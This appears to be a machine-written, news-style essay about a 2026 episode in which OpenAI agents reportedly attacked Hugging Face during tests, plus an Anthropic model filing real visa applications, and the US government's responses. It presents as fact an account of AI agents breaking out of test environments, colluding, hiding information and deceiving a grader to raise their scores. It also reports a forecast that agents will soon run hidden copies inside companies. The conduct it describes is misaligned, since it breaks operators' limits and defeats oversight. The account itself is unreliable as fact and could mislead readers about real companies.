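The AI break-ins of 2026 meet some of the five conditions. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and agents reached websites in several countries. But no international body for AI combines expertise and diplomatic standing as the nuclear agency does, and the leading countries are competing to build AI.

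### The American response to the Hugging Face breach

On 3 August 2026 the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to him the same day. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, they asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could run them safely. Bird said "this is exactly what we are worried about", so the breach seems to have confirmed her fears rather than changed her mind.

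Congress passed no law in response that autumn. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that the chance to act before the November elections was almost gone. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

President Trump preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a promise to adopt safety policies, including internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, outside audits, and reviews by boards of directors. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according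 to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The Trump administration took a firmer line after Anthropic reported that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials Trump had appointed five days earlier, said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this "not optional", but *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the group's statement did not explain how it would enforce the demand or penalise companies.

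The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and commissioned a report on AI risks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, says the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The force has until about mid-February to recommend how the government should oversee AI, and its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory incident reports.

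On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. Unlike most of the reporting laws described earlier, this definition covers cases that harm nobody outside the company. The agencies also want to hear about near misses. The breach was not the only reason for the guidance, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces to a White House plan from July 2025 and a workshop in May 2026.

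The steps differ in how much they require:

| Step in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Letters from the House subcommittee and the attorneys general, 3 August | Requests, with the possibility of legal action later |
| Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, by late August | Binding, but it seeks information rather than safer tests |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force's disclosure demand, 9 October | Described as compulsory, with no stated penalty |
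| Guidance from three agencies, 16 October | Voluntary |

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The European Union's investigation has firmer legal powers, but they come from a law that predates the breach.

Trump does not seem to have changed his mind about the danger of AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" after several company leaders called for slower development. He promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said existing courts could deal with wrongdoing, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Yet as a precaution,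 his own officials demanded incident reports and began designing a system to collect them.

Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, opposes a slowdown for a different reason. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he acknowledges concerns about controlling advanced systems but argues that America's adversaries would keep developing them. His argument doesn't depend on doubting the danger, so a more alarming incident would not rebut it.

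Voters may have more influence than the breach had on its own. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But many communities oppose data centres because of their demand for electricity, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting them. Because the poll grouped AI with data centres, it doesn't show how many people were worried about models escaping human control.

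By early December, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, which the article says would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The government may therefore already have more influence over releases than the accord suggests. The Super Intelligence Force had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary and predicted that new legislation would be hard to pass.

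### A security lapse or a tendency in the models

Bird blamed the breach on OpenAI, which she said had "so badly managed a security test" that its model could attack another company. Clayton takes a similar view of developers in general. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. If the problem was careless security, the natural remedies are more secure tests, compensation for victims and penalties for the company at fault.

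Others think the breach revealed a tendency that could appear wherever developers train similar models. If so, repairing one company's systems would not be enough. This interpretation supports monitoring across the industry, shared reports of near misses, and tests of how models behave when they have a chance to break the rules. It also gives some support to slowing development if developers cannot yet remove the tendency.

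The Justice Department's new task force addresses neither problem directly. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force is mainly concerned with misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies, but nobody was misusing the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google suggest that the problem was not confined to OpenAI, although a faulty test environment at a shared contractor contributed to some of them. The visa applications are stronger evidence, because the model was only filling in a form. The best evidence of a tendency comes from the test that OpenAI later built from ExploitGym tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding systems too often for weak security alone to explain. GPT-6 Astra did better, which suggests that training can reduce the tendency, but AISI's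 results suggest that training has not removed it.

Both interpretations can be right. If agents try to break out 1,000 times a year and the barriers fail 1% of the time, ten attempts will succeed. Halving either the attempts or the failure rate would prevent five of them. OpenAI's poor security during training may also have helped teach the main model to try to break out.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment in her own name. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, and was surprised by how many had cooperated and how hard they had worked to deceive the grader. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. She thought agents would probably be able to run hidden copies of themselves there within another six months.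 Future agents might also cover their tracks better, so this could be the last clear warning.

Sceptical readers offered the simpler explanation that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that exchanging messages, hiding information and influencing the grader were useful ways to do it. One reader asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet. Another doubted that AI could, within six months, get the robots or weapons it would need for a takeover, though Cotra had applied the six-month figure only to the ability to hide inside a company.

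The sceptics' explanation fits the investigators' finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. That explanation is only partly reassuring, because the agents attacked another company for a test score, and more capable agents could do more damage for equally trivial reasons. Disconnecting the test machines would have contained these agents, but developers also want agents to do useful work on connected machines.

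Cotra's forecast about hidden copies is easier to test than her "more than halfway" estimate, since there is no agreed scale for the distance to a takeover. A developer could build a sealed replica of its own network, instruct a model to hide a copy of itself there, and see whether security staff could find it without being told where to look.
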